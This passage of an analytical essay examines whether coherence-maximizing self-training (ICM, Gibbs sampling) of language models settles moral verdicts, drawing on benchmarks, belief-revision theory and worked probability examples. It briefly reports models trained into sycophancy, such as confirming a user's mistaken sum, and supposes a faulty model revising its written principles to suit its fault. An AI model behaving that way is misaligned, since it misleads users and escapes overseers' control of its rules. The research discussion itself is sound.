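Some of these gains may have little to do with coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues found that showing a base model examples with random labels could close much of the gap on other tasks, but this comparison doesn't include that condition. Even randomly labeled examples show a base model what kind of answer to give. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the prompts in the original ICM code ended with a stray space, which slightly lowered the scores of models asked directly. If Alizadeh and colleagues reused that format, their starting figures may be a little too low. Both problems make it harder to attribute the gains to the search for agreement among labels, though neither would explain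 why ICM's labels agree with the crowd so often.

### Agreement with a crowd

The scores on both benchmarks measure how often a model agrees with particular groups of people. The Norm Bank's judgments came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Language models learn from text with a similar slant, so a high score could partly reflect what these groups and the training text have in common. Alizadeh and colleagues themselves describe the Norm Bank as a record of what its participants think, not as a moral standard.

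ETHICS also excludes ambiguous items and uses agreement thresholds, such as four out of five annotators. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs an answer key, but it removes the cases where moral theories are most likely to conflict. Nearly everyone condemns feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog. A utilitarian can point to the dog's suffering, a deontologist to the duty not to harm it, and a person with no theory to the cruelty of the act. When a model also condemns it, we can't tell from the verdict which of these ideas the model used, if any.

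Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. The sample item requires little of either. It compares two afternoons in which the writer plays hide and seek with a younger brother. In one, the brother giggles whenever he is caught; in the other, the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. Choosing the more pleasant afternoon means guessing which the annotators would enjoy more, and a person could guess right or wrong whether or not they accept utilitarianism. The score of 60% is therefore poor evidence that models resist utilitarian verdicts, and even a score of 95% would have been poor evidence that they favour them.

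Each framework has its own items and its own score, so no two frameworks were applied to the same verdict, and the paper doesn't report pooling them in one run. Even in a pooled run, each item's wording would indicate which concept to apply, since one kind concerns what is "more pleasant" and another what counts as a "reasonable exemption". A model could therefore answer all four kinds correctly without resolving any conflict between pleasure and duty.

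### Human rights and repeated sentences

A third test combined 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". Alizadeh and colleagues counted a failure when a model didn't affirm a group's rights. Base models failed on 11.97% of claims on average and chat models on 9.85%, while ICM's labels failed on 4.1%. The improvement was largest for appearance, continent of origin, race and socioeconomic status, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

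This could show that a principle of equal rights is salient to the models, but the nearly identical wording of the claims could produce the same result. The same right appears 213 times with only the group changed, so any method that makes labels predict one another will tend to give all 213 claims the same answer. If most groups already have the correct label for property ownership, the others will probably get it too.

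In a second version of the test, every statement says what ought to be the case, for example that a group "should have the right" to own property. The expected answer is always "true", so a model that labelled everything "true" would make no mistakes. Mutual predictability also favours this degenerate solution when consistency checks don't prevent it. In the first version, seven of the 38 statements describe abuses, such as being held in slavery, and apparently require the answer "false". Labelling everything "true" would therefore get 18% of the claims wrong, far more than ICM did.

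The statements about abuses raise a different problem. One says that a group, such as people from North Korea, is arbitrarily arrested, detained or exiled. A model that answers "true" may be reporting a fact, but it would apparently fail the test. So some of the improvement on these items could come from replacing accurate descriptions with a uniform moral answer.

### Naming whose values are meant

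If coherence favoured one moral outlook, ICM should have trouble recovering its opposite. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applies ICM to claims about how particular groups answer opinion surveys. One claim states that most Republicans would say men and women approach parenting in basically different ways. ICM's labels matched the majority answer 89% of the time for Democrats and 90% for Republicans, but only 76% for independents.

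The same procedure recovered two sets of political values that often conflict. The group's name directed the model to one set, and coherence determined the individual answers. However, these claims are about what a group would say, and a model can predict Republican answers without agreeing with them. The experiment shows that both outlooks are coherent enough for ICM to find, but not which one ICM would choose if the prompt asked for the right answer and named no group.

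Some evidence suggests that models don't start out neutral between them. Mahbub and colleagues also asked a chat model to answer politically sensitive questions on behalf of each group, and a second model scored from 0 to 5 how well the answers represented that group. Without examples, the answers scored 4.75 for Democrats and 2.80 for Republicans. Adding examples selected by ICM raised the Republican score to 3.88 and barely changed the Democratic one. The initial gap suggests that some outlooks need more prompting than others, although a chat model's default isn't the same as a base model's.

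A coherent set of examples also seems to convey a group's outlook better than an incoherent one. Mahbub and colleagues altered some of ICM's labels at random until the set was much less coherent but equally accurate, then used each set to guide a chat model on new questions. They report that the incoherent examples led to scores about eight points lower on both of their surveys, though their results table seems to imply a loss of about five points on the survey covering 13 countries. Coherence alone doesn't ensure that the examples convey the right concept, because a coherent set can convey a wrong one just as clearly.

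A few labels from people may be enough to correct the direction. ICM did badly at predicting opinion in Nigeria, so the researchers supplied the correct answer to one question in each of four runs, choosing the question whose label was hardest to predict from the others. Accuracy on new questions rose by 33 points to 70%. When they supplied answers to randomly chosen questions instead, accuracy was only 42%. A developer could try the same with moral concepts, for instance by labelling one case in which kindness and honesty conflict. Training would then use outside labels, and whoever chose the label would strongly influence all the other verdicts.

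### When political leaning replaces truth

A clear instruction doesn't always bring out the intended concept. Canavan and colleagues tested this with LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each statement was factually correct and used various methods to draw out its answers without task labels. The answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness for all methods except one family, which combined many predictors.

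The methods included feeding a model's predictions back to it as examples, and several probes, which look for a direction in the model's activations that separates true claims from false ones. ICM wasn't among them. It seems likely to have the same weakness, since it also rewards labels that follow any single clear pattern, but these results don't measure its error rate. Part of the problem may also come from the model itself, because asking it directly, without examples, apparently led to the same confusion.

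The problem also occurs outside politics. When the researchers used a second dataset to ask whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Feeding predictions back was the exception. The combined predictors failed despite having done well on LIAR, so a method can evidently avoid one misleading feature and still follow another.

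Canavan and colleagues varied salience directly by adding irrelevant features to pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. The model had to pick the correct solution from each pair, and the added feature favoured one of the two at random.

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A remark that a professor gave one of the two answers | a drop of more than 10 points |
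| Extra punctuation in one solution | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense in one solution | within 2 points |

None of the three features helped to find the correct answer, yet the professor's opinion misled the model far more than the punctuation or the tense. The researchers suggest that the opinion is more salient to the model, but this explanation is partly circular because they didn't measure salience separately from how much each feature misled the model. Still, the ranking is plausible, and it matters for moral cases because stories often mention what a parent, a priest or a friend thought of the act. A method that looks for any clean way to sort the stories could sort them by who approved of the act.

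The mix of training examples matters too, because a method can find a distinction only if the examples vary along it. As expected, some probes did much worse when every mathematical solution in the training set was correct. But they did at least as well as on a balanced set when every solution was incorrect, which surprised the researchers. A set of moral stories in which every act is wrong might similarly teach a model some distinction other than the one between right and wrong.

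### Confidence where there is no answer key

None of the methods reliably stayed noncommittal about politics when Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. To measure how far each method fell short, the researchers took the truth scores it gave to the claims and calculated

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

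where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on mathematics and Var(X) is the variance of an equal mixture of both kinds of claim. A value near 1 means that the political scores cluster tightly in the middle. If the two kinds of claim have the same spread and the same average, the value is 0.5. Every method that did without labels for the task stayed below 0.6. In other words, the scores were about as extreme on disputed political questions as on arithmetic.

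The methods failed for different reasons. Some had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the artificial mixture made easy. More worryingly, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that the procedure of feeding predictions back to the model ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. The prompt hadn't asked for liberal answers or named any group.

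That outcome has two possible explanations. Liberal verdicts on guns, taxes and welfare express moral commitments, so the model may have labelled the claims according to the cluster of values it rated most plausible. Or it may have labelled them by the style and vocabulary of one political side. Testing the model on liberal conclusions written in conservative language, and conservative conclusions written in liberal language, would help separate the two explanations. If the labels followed the language, the model would have learned a feature of the prose.

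### Whether coherence favours a moral theory

No experiment so far shows that pressure for coherence leads models to utilitarianism or any other moral theory. The results of Alizadeh and colleagues best fit a loose cluster of widely shared judgments, which a model can apply to ordinary cases without a unifying theory. The evidence that training can bring out a non-moral feature instead comes from factual tasks and from methods related to ICM, but it is strong enough that researchers should test for such a feature before attributing any moral concept to a model.

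When asked, the five assistants in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* named the ethical framework behind each of their answers, and utilitarianism and deontology together accounted for at least 75% of the replies. But Gemini 3 Flash called its reasoning utilitarian about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 called 41 to 45% of its answers deontological, the highest share of the five. Turning on written reasoning moved the models in different directions. These results don't suggest that all models would converge on a single theory, and a model can name a theory without having used it to reach the verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that training can also change how a model argues more than it changes the quality of its judgments.

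A direct test would use cases on which the theories disagree, all with the same question, such as whether the act is permissible. The cases could include lies that spare someone pain, promises broken for a greater benefit, and harm to one person that saves several. A researcher would label every case three ways, as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a typical crowd would, and calculate the mutual predictability of each set of labels. The researcher would then run ICM from several random starts and see which set its labels came closest to.

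The score could favour one moral concept while the search ends at another. A strict theory settles every case by one rule, so after enough examples a model may predict the theory's labels more easily than the crowd's, which contain many exceptions. If it gave the utilitarian labels an average probability of 0.90 and the crowd's 0.85, the scores for 100 cases would be about −11 and −16, so the utilitarian labels would score higher. The search could still end at the crowd's verdicts, because the model produces those first. A more thorough search, or one that starts from a few utilitarian labels, might then lead the same base model to give utilitarian verdicts.

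## When a principle gives way, when a case does, and when a distinction is drawn

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the principle that lying is always wrong, and 0.80 to the verdict that praising a friend's bad dinner is permissible. Reflective equilibrium calls for adjusting the principle and the verdict until they agree. As Fanselow objects in a dissertation on the method, this requires a revision but doesn't settle which of the two to revise. One could keep the more certain belief, or the one it would be worse to give up. One could also set the principle aside and compare the case with similar ones.

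### Keeping the belief one is surer of

Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, find the appeal to confidence in the method's founding texts. Nelson Goodman wrote in 1954 that people amend a rule when it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it violates a rule they are unwilling to amend. The reason to rely on confidence is that if two beliefs can't both be right and nothing else bears on them, giving up the less probable one is less likely to be a mistake. If we treat the two probabilities above as independent, keeping the verdict and dropping the principle scores 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, and the reverse scores 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, so the principle gives way. If the model had given the principle 0.90, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.18, and the verdict would give way.

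People can be confident in a principle for a bad reason. Lerner and Leslie point out that people often accept "all ducks lay eggs", which is false, because "ducks lay eggs" is true. The true sentence is a generic, which means a generalisation that allows exceptions. In one experiment they describe, four-year-olds saw eight invented animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. On 21% of trials the children agreed that "all of these gorps" had curly hair, but on 51% they agreed that "all gorps" did. Adults in that study didn't make this mistake, but Lerner and Leslie argue that adults do make it about morality. In their view, people feel sure that lying is always wrong because they confuse this with the generic "lying is wrong", which a harmless lie doesn't refute.

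A model trained on people's writing may have picked up the same confusion, in which case its 0.60 for the strict principle partly reflects its confidence in the loose one. A researcher could check by asking the model about "lying is wrong" and "lying is always wrong" separately. If the answers barely differ, the model's confidence in the strict principle shouldn't count for much against its verdict on the dinner.

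Judgments about cases may be unreliable too. Lerner and Leslie quote Peter Singer's suggestion that many of them derive from discarded religious systems and outdated customs, so it might be best to start again from self-evident axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that even professional philosophers judge hypothetical cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Brophy recommends, addresses such doubts by drawing on background theories from psychology and other fields. A theory of framing effects, for example, could give a reason to put less weight on a verdict. By that standard, a probability of 0.80 that drops when someone reorders the question deserves less weight than one that stays the same.

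### Keeping the belief that would cost most to lose

Someone may be almost certain what she had for breakfast, yet being corrected would barely affect her other beliefs. Giving up her belief that other people can suffer would be much more disruptive, because a great many of her other beliefs depend on it. The formal theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded in the 1980s, captures this difference by ranking beliefs by entrenchment, so that the less entrenched ones are given up when beliefs conflict.

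In this ranking, two beliefs together are exactly as entrenched as the weaker one, whereas two independent uncertain beliefs are less probable together than either is alone. So if we rank the verdicts on the three kind lies by their starting probabilities and treat the link as beyond question, we keep the verdict on the dinner no matter how many weaker verdicts oppose it. The faster version of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) behaves the same way, but if we multiply probabilities instead, enough weaker verdicts can outweigh a stronger one.

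The best argument for the approach is that it limits how much a revision disrupts a person's other beliefs. It would be reckless to abandon the idea that deception is usually wrong over one compliment about a dinner, because a person who did so could no longer explain her verdicts on fraud, perjury and broken contracts. But the theory takes the ranking of beliefs as given, and a central belief can be false. Under the theory, a slave owner whose whole outlook rested on racial hierarchy should suppress his sympathy for one enslaved man. The original version also requires a person to accept every new belief and revise the old ones to fit. That is reasonable for a reliable report about the world, but a new moral intuition may itself be wrong. Later versions allow a person to reject it.

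Researchers can't read such a ranking directly off a language model, but they could approximate it by training each of several copies of the model to deny a different moral claim and counting how many of its other verdicts change. A claim whose denial changed hundreds of verdicts would be more entrenched than one whose denial changed five.

### Comparing one case with another

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's moral consistency reasoning, the process behind the story of Jan and Marius, needs no stated principle. Paulo sets out its five steps using Singer's drowning child and starving child:

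1. Quick intuition judges both cases. One must save the drowning child but needn't send money to the starving one.
2. Slower reasoning notices that the cases are alike and the verdicts are not. It may propose a difference, such as distance.
3. Intuition tests the proposal. If distance seems morally irrelevant, the inconsistency becomes uncomfortable, which motivates the person to resolve it.
4. The person either revises the less tenable verdict or looks for another difference.
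5. If she finds one, she tests it on a new case, and the process starts again.

This procedure is valuable because it tests distinctions fairly. A person can keep both verdicts only if the difference she cites also holds up in the next case. People who disagree about moral theory can also use it to reason together, since they need only share some reactions to cases.

Step 4, however, requires a judgment about which verdict is less tenable, and the comparison doesn't supply that judgment. Harman (2015), in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics*, describes readers who accept Singer's link and reason backwards from it. They are sure that they don't have to give away lots of money, so they conclude that a man needn't save a drowning child at the cost of muddying his suit. According to Paulo, Marius's mother went the other way because she was much more certain about Marius than about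 Jan. The last step therefore depends on confidence, so the doubts about where confidence comes from apply here too.

People can also differ in what they see as relevant. Paulo notes that the mother's reasoning depended on her seeing Jan, a fellow Norwegian, as one of her own group. The procedure also doesn't help with some dilemmas. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, and both choices seemed right. He hadn't judged two similar cases differently, so he had no inconsistency to remove. Paulo would supplement the procedure with analogies and tentative rules, much as judges in common-law systems build on earlier rulings.

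People can also skip the comparison and match their first answer. In Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, Carol proposes five years in prison for a homeless person who steals $10,000. Asked next about a banker who steals $10 million, she is inclined to say about ten years, but she remembers her first answer and says life. If she did this only to be consistent, without examining the conflict, it would be false consistency in the essay's terms, because five years may have been too harsh to begin with. Training that stores a model's reply to one prompt and copies it to another also skips the comparison.

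### What people do when their judgments conflict

A single counterexample can weaken people's belief in a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked some participants about a case in which killing one person for his organs would save five patients. Others read a control story. Both groups then used an unmarked slider to rate the principle that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever saves the most lives. About six hours later, 67 participants returned and rated it again. Among them, those who had read the organ case rated the principle 0.79 standard deviations lower than the controls at first, and 0.59 lower after the delay.

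In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. When a control participant and a reader of the organ case were paired at random, the control participant had rated the principle higher 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. So people seem to revise the principle without being asked.

These experiments don't show that principles generally give way. Nearly everyone condemns the killing in the organ case, so a rule based on confidence would predict this result. The researchers compared groups and didn't measure each person's view of the principle beforehand. They also acknowledge that some participants might not take "whatever means necessary" to include killing. For them, the organ case may only have clarified what the principle meant. Horne and colleagues also expect that people with strong convictions, especially publicly stated ones, might deny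 that the case bears on the principle.

Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi studied conflicts between cases in *Fallible but improvable*, which was on the programme of ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In the main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Any difference between the two ratings counted as an inconsistency, and 62% of pairs were inconsistent. When participants rated the cases again, they fully resolved 46% of the inconsistencies overall, left 30% the same size, made 7% larger and reduced the rest.

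The table compares three ways of presenting the second round. Each person's score is the sum of the gaps between their paired ratings, and the average score can range from 0 to 25.

| Second round | Inconsistencies fully resolved | Same size as before | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately again | 38% | 37% | 5.11 to 3.68 |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 25% | 5.10 to 2.98 |
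| Both cases on one screen, after a question about consistency | 51% | 29% | 5.26 to 2.82 |

Showing the cases together clearly improved consistency. In the third group, the researchers also showed participants their original ratings and asked whether these were consistent, but this didn't improve consistency further by a statistically significant amount. Some participants resolved inconsistencies without openly acknowledging them, while others left inconsistencies in place even after recognising them.

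Chance could account for some of the changes. In the group that saw the cases separately, 39% of pairs were consistent at the start, and 38% of the inconsistent ones later became consistent. People who answered again with no memory of the first round would make roughly the same share of inconsistent pairs consistent. But they would also make many consistent pairs inconsistent, so the average score would stay near 5.1. It instead fell to 3.68, which is good evidence that people became more consistent.

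These scores can't show which judgment changed. A participant who first rated two cases 2 and 5 could settle on 2 for both, 5 for both, or a value in between, and each would count as a full resolution. An unchanged pair isn't always a failure either, because a participant who saw a relevant difference that the researchers missed would have had good reason to keep both ratings.

In an experiment, Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) used a pair of dilemmas that people usually judge differently, a contrast often explained by whether the harm is intended or only a side effect. When participants considered the two together, they dropped that distinction. Some endorsed acting in both cases because it saved more lives, while others rejected acting in both. The researchers warn that judging cases together may polarise moral opinion. The result is also awkward for anyone who thinks that intention matters,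 because a comparison meant to improve people's judgments removed a distinction that many philosophers defend.

An outsider may notice an inconsistency more easily, as Marius did for his mother. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found in two experiments with representative British samples that people more readily recognised inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own.

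### When the written principles can't change

In some training for language models, when a principle conflicts with a verdict on a case, only the verdict can change. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using written principles, and the rewritten replies become training data. Brophy points out that people write these principles and the process doesn't revise them.

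The model still has to interpret the principles, which Brophy compares to how the US Supreme Court can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it. Suppose the list includes "lying is wrong". A model that reads this as a universal rule will withdraw its approval of the lie about the dinner. A model that reads it as a generic can keep that approval, treat polite praise as an exception and condemn the lie about the manuscript. This second reading has the same effect as drawing a distinction, but it is harder to notice than an amendment because the wording of the principle stays the same. Researchers could detect it by replacing "lying is wrong" with "lying is always wrong" and counting how many verdicts change.

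Brophy would rather give such rules heavy weight but leave them open to revision. He follows Rawls, who considered the principle that whatever the majority wants is just. Rawls gave up this principle because it conflicts with the judgment that nobody may override a person's freedom of conscience. If the principle had been on a fixed list of rules, he would have had to give up the judgment instead.

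A good reason to keep principles fixed during training, however, is that a model with a fault could revise a principle to suit the fault. The sycophantic models that Africa and Mani trained, for instance, might have revised the principle of honesty to permit confirming a user's mistaken sum. Developers could instead record the cases in which a firm verdict conflicts with a principle, and let people decide between training runs whether to amend the principle. The model's verdicts would then count as evidence about the principles, but the model could not rewrite them.

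### Giving the link a credence

The earlier calculation treated it as certain that all the kind lies must receive the same verdict. If a model instead has a credence p, or degree of confidence, in that link, rejecting the link becomes an option with its own score.

As before, the starting probabilities of "permissible" are 0.80 for the dinner (A), 0.30 for the manuscript (B) and 0.25 for the report (C), and we treat these and the link as independent. With A and B, the best option that keeps the link is to judge both lies permissible, which scores 0.24p. If the model rejects the link, it can keep both of its original verdicts, which scores 0.80 × 0.70 × (1 − p), or 0.56(1 − p). The two scores are equal when

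p = 0.56 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.70

so below 0.70 the model does best to reject the link. With all three lies, the best option that keeps the link is to judge them all wrong, which scores 0.105p. Rejecting it scores 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 × (1 − p), or 0.42(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 0.42 / 0.525 = 0.80.

| Credence in the link | With A and B | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | reject the link | reject the link |
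| 0.75 | change the verdict on B | reject the link |
| 0.90 | change the verdict on B | change the verdict on A |

At a credence of 0.75, the model keeps its verdict on the manuscript when the report is added. With two lies, changing that verdict takes less revision than rejecting the link. With three, keeping the link would require the model to change its firmest verdict, so drawing a distinction takes less revision.

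A researcher has to measure p before drawing the model's attention to the conflict, because the conflict is itself evidence against the link. If the verdicts on A and B are independent, they agree with a probability of only 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. Once the model rules out the combinations that the link forbids, a credence of 0.70 falls to

0.70 × 0.38 / (0.70 × 0.38 + 0.30) = 0.47

If we ask a model whether two cases are alike just after showing it that it judged them differently, the thresholds for its credence are therefore 0.47 for two lies and 0.40 for three. Applying the 0.70 threshold to that credence would make the model reject too many links.

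The calculation also links either all three cases or none of them. A more natural view would link the manuscript and the report, because both writers rely on the praise, and leave the dinner separate. This view preserves all three original verdicts and still requires the model to judge the two lies about writing alike.

Without a further check, a model could escape any inconsistency by lowering p. Campbell and Kumar's fifth step provides that check. Suppose the model says that the dinner is different because the host doesn't rely on the praise. A researcher can then ask about a cook who does rely on it, because she is serving a trial dinner before opening a restaurant. If the model excuses false praise there too, it hasn't applied its own distinction, and its credence in the original link should go back up.

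Training that hard-codes the link sets p to 1. The score for rejecting the link is then zero, so the model has to change one of its verdicts, however confident it is in both. ICM's consistency checks and training on paired prompts both do this. Setting p to 1 does no harm when only the order or lettering of the options changes, because p should be close to 1 anyway.

Training a model to give two cases the same verdict is a mistake when the cases differ in a way that matters. If only one version of the broken promise mentions the friend's night at the hospital, a model trained to judge both versions the same way learns to ignore that detail. Its measured consistency goes up, so the mistake would look like an improvement on the usual test. Developers could reduce this risk by asking several people, before they see the model's verdicts, whether each pair of cases differs in any relevant way.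 They would then require matching verdicts only for pairs on which nearly everyone says no. Barak Corren's results suggest asking about the difference directly, since people who only judge two cases side by side may discard a distinction they would otherwise have defended.

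## Whether the starting dispositions fix the result

Consistency training uses no outside labels, so one might think that a model's starting dispositions already settle the verdicts it will end with, and that training only draws them out. The argument has three premises:

1. The training signal contains nothing but the model's own probabilities.
2. Those probabilities determine which set of verdicts is the most coherent.
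3. Training reaches that set.

Each of the three premises is only partly true, so the final verdicts also depend a good deal on the developer's choices and on chance. If all three were fully true, someone who knew every starting probability could predict every final verdict, and a developer who disliked the outcome would have to start from a different model.

### What the researcher adds

The model supplies the labels, but a researcher chooses the cases, words them, decides which ones must receive the same verdict, and weights the terms of the score. In the kind lies example, adding the report reversed the verdict on the dinner without changing any starting probability. In the broken promise example, changing only the target reversed the verdict.

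When the only rule is that a verdict must not depend on how the options are lettered, it is fair to say that all the moral content comes from the model, since cases and weights aren't moral opinions. But a rule that links the verdicts on two kind lies is itself a moral judgment, so a researcher who builds it into the training supplies part of the answer.

The number of cases also affects the result. Qiu and colleagues warn that unlabelled questions from one narrow area can outweigh what the model learned about that area in pretraining. If a developer trained a model on many thousands of invented stories about flattery, the model's verdicts might depend more on how those stories fit together than on what people have written about flattery.

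Even a purely technical setting can change the result. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds. In each round, the model saw a random share of its current answers as examples and answered the remaining problems again. They repeated this with 100 random draws of problems and tried every setting on each draw. Accuracy started at 24.9% on average. It ended at 35.6% when a quarter of the answers served as examples, but at only 27.7% when 85% of them did. In the better setting, the best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, so the choice of when to stop also matters. (Picking the best round in hindsight exaggerates the difference, and it requires an answer key.)

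### Ties and near-ties

Even after the researcher has fixed all these choices, two sets of verdicts can be equally coherent. If a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.70 for one lie and 0.30 for another, and the two verdicts must match, then "both permissible" and "both wrong" each score 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Exact ties should be rare in a real model, but near-ties should be common in contested cases.

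The effect of a near-tie depends on how strictly the method picks the best set. Qiu and colleagues don't compute the most coherent set directly. They draw sets at random, with

probability of a set ∝ 2^(βχ)

where χ is the set's coherence (the logarithm of its joint probability under the starting model) and β controls how strongly the draw favours coherent sets. In one of the earlier calculations, "all permissible" had a probability of 0.168 and "all wrong" had 0.132. If those are the only options, a method with β = 1 ends at "all permissible" 56% of the time. With β = 10 the figure is 92%, so about one run in twelve would still condemn all three lies. The starting dispositions fix the odds of each outcome, and chance does the rest.

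Raising β without limit removes near-ties but not exact ties. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether everything a model learned in pretraining is enough to determine a single best equilibrium.

### Where the search begins

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) starts from about eight random labels, which Wen and colleagues chose as a compromise. With no labels, the model couldn't identify the task, and its answers were close to random. In preliminary experiments, labelling every example at the outset often trapped the search in a poor set of labels, whether those initial labels were random or were the model's own answers to each question asked in isolation.

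Both results count against the premise that training reaches the most coherent set. The random labels could determine where the search ended, even though they carry no information about the model's dispositions. The model's own isolated answers, which reflect its dispositions most directly, could also keep the search from finding better labels.

The best evidence for the premise is a theorem about Gibbs sampling, the search method that Qiu and colleagues use. The sampler repeatedly picks a question at random, holds all the other answers fixed, and draws a new answer from the model's probabilities given those answers, raised to the power β. If the sampler can get from any set of answers to any other by changing one answer at a time, then the share of time it spends at each set approaches the distribution above, where each set's probability is proportional to 2^(βχ), whatever answers it starts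 with.

The proof compares two sets of answers that differ in only one. The ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution equals the ratio of the model's probabilities for the two differing answers, given all the others, raised to the power β. The sampler uses those same probabilities to move between the two sets. Once the sets follow the target distribution, moves between the two are therefore equally frequent in each direction, and the distribution doesn't change. Because the sampler can reach every set, no other distribution is stable. Qiu and colleagues present this as a standard result.

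In the limit, the initial labels no longer affect the result, but the starting model's probabilities still do because they define χ. This supports the claim that the start fixes the result, provided that "start" means the model's probabilities and not the initial labels.

### How long the limit can take

A sampler may be unable to get from one set of verdicts to another. The hypothetical authors excuse all three kind lies, only one of them, or none, so the model gives a probability of zero to every set with exactly two permissible lies. A sampler that changes one verdict at a time would have to pass through such a set to get from "all wrong" to "all permissible". A run that starts at "all wrong" can therefore never reach "all permissible", the most coherent set, and a run that starts at "all permissible" can never leave it.

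If instead about one author in a thousand holds each of the three missing views, the theorem applies. With β = 1, a run that starts from a set excusing at most one lie takes about 1,000 steps on average to reach "all permissible". With β = 10, the sampler should spend 98% of its time there in the long run. But from a set that excuses only one lie, the chance of excusing a second at any given step is less than 1 in 10²². No real run would be long enough for that to happen, so in practice the initial labels would decide the verdicts.

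Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler may explore very slowly when β is high, and they recommend keeping β moderate and stopping early. In preliminary runs on the mathematics problems, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, and results varied more from one random seed to the next. They reduced both problems by drawing half of the new answers with the initial examples in the prompt instead of the current ones. This makes the run more stable, but by letting the initial answers keep their influence.

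### Starting from a different model

If starting dispositions matter as much as the theorem implies, different models should find different things coherent. Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of Qwen3 model: base models, chat models trained on human preferences, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers. Each scored the coherence of replies that eight other models had written to open-ended research questions. The researchers then checked whether the models with higher coherence scores also had higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one.

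Small base, chat and reasoning models gave similar results. As the models grew, the match between coherence and ratings improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, and that training on checkable tasks partly restores it.

The finding is tentative because each correlation is based on only eight rated models, and popular replies aren't always true. The researchers scored existing texts and didn't train any model towards the scores, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would turn out after training. Africa and Mani's experiments are more informative about that, since the same training increased sycophancy in base models but not in assistants.

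Qiu and colleagues also propose choosing the starting model for its values. If developers start from a model that has had safety training, deceptive answers should be hard to predict from its other answers, so maximising coherence would tend to remove them. This could work well, but the values would come from whoever supplied the labels for the safety training. Consistency training would spread those values, including any mistakes in them, to more cases.

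### Self-training in simulated societies

Betz and Richardson followed models all the way from contradictory beliefs to a settled state. Each of the 120 models they had trained on simulated societies went through four separate runs of self-training, with 600 steps in each run:

1. The researchers drew 200 prompts from sentences the model strongly believed.
2. The model continued each prompt into five short texts.
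3. The researchers kept the well-formed sentences from the texts the model scored most highly.
4. They trained the model to predict the ranking word ("taller" or "shorter", say) in those sentences.

The models had learned from authors who drew conclusions, so they tended to draw conclusions in their own texts. A model might write a sentence because it followed from the two before it, even if it gave that sentence a low probability on its own. Training on the sentence then raised its probability. This procedure is likely to use strong beliefs as premises and overwrite weak ones, which roughly matches the rule of keeping the belief one is surer of.

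Consistency training cut the share of violated constraints from about 15% to less than 4% in models trained on 15 authors who disagreed a lot and left many implications unstated. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. During consistency training, the models' beliefs changed most at the beginning, then more and more slowly, and their distance from the starting beliefs seemed to level off. Models that started out more coherent changed less.

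This is good evidence that self-training can stabilize and that the starting state affects how far the beliefs move, but it isn't evidence that the starting state determines the final beliefs. Betz and Richardson measured distance by KL divergence from the initial beliefs, and two runs can end equally far from the start while disagreeing with each other. The four runs of each model would test this well, since they had the same starting dispositions and differed only by chance. But the published curves average over many models, so they don't show whether the four runs ended with the same beliefs.

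### The order in which conflicts are settled

The final verdicts can also depend on which conflict a model resolves first. Take the three kind lies again, with 0.80 for the dinner (A), 0.30 for the manuscript (B) and 0.25 for the report (C), and with the same strict link and independent starting verdicts. The model now trains on two of the lies until its confidence in their common verdict reaches 0.95, before the third is added.

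If the model is trained on A and B first, "both permissible" beats "both wrong" by 0.24 to 0.14, and training raises that verdict to 0.95. When C is added, "all permissible" scores 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.238 and "all wrong" scores 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.038, so the model judges all three permissible. If it is trained on B and C first, "both wrong" beats "both permissible" by 0.525 to 0.075. Once training has strengthened that verdict, adding A (the dinner) can't overturn it.

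| Settled first | All permissible | All wrong | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.238 | 0.038 | permissible |
| A and C | 0.285 | 0.035 | permissible |
| B and C | 0.040 | 0.190 | wrong |
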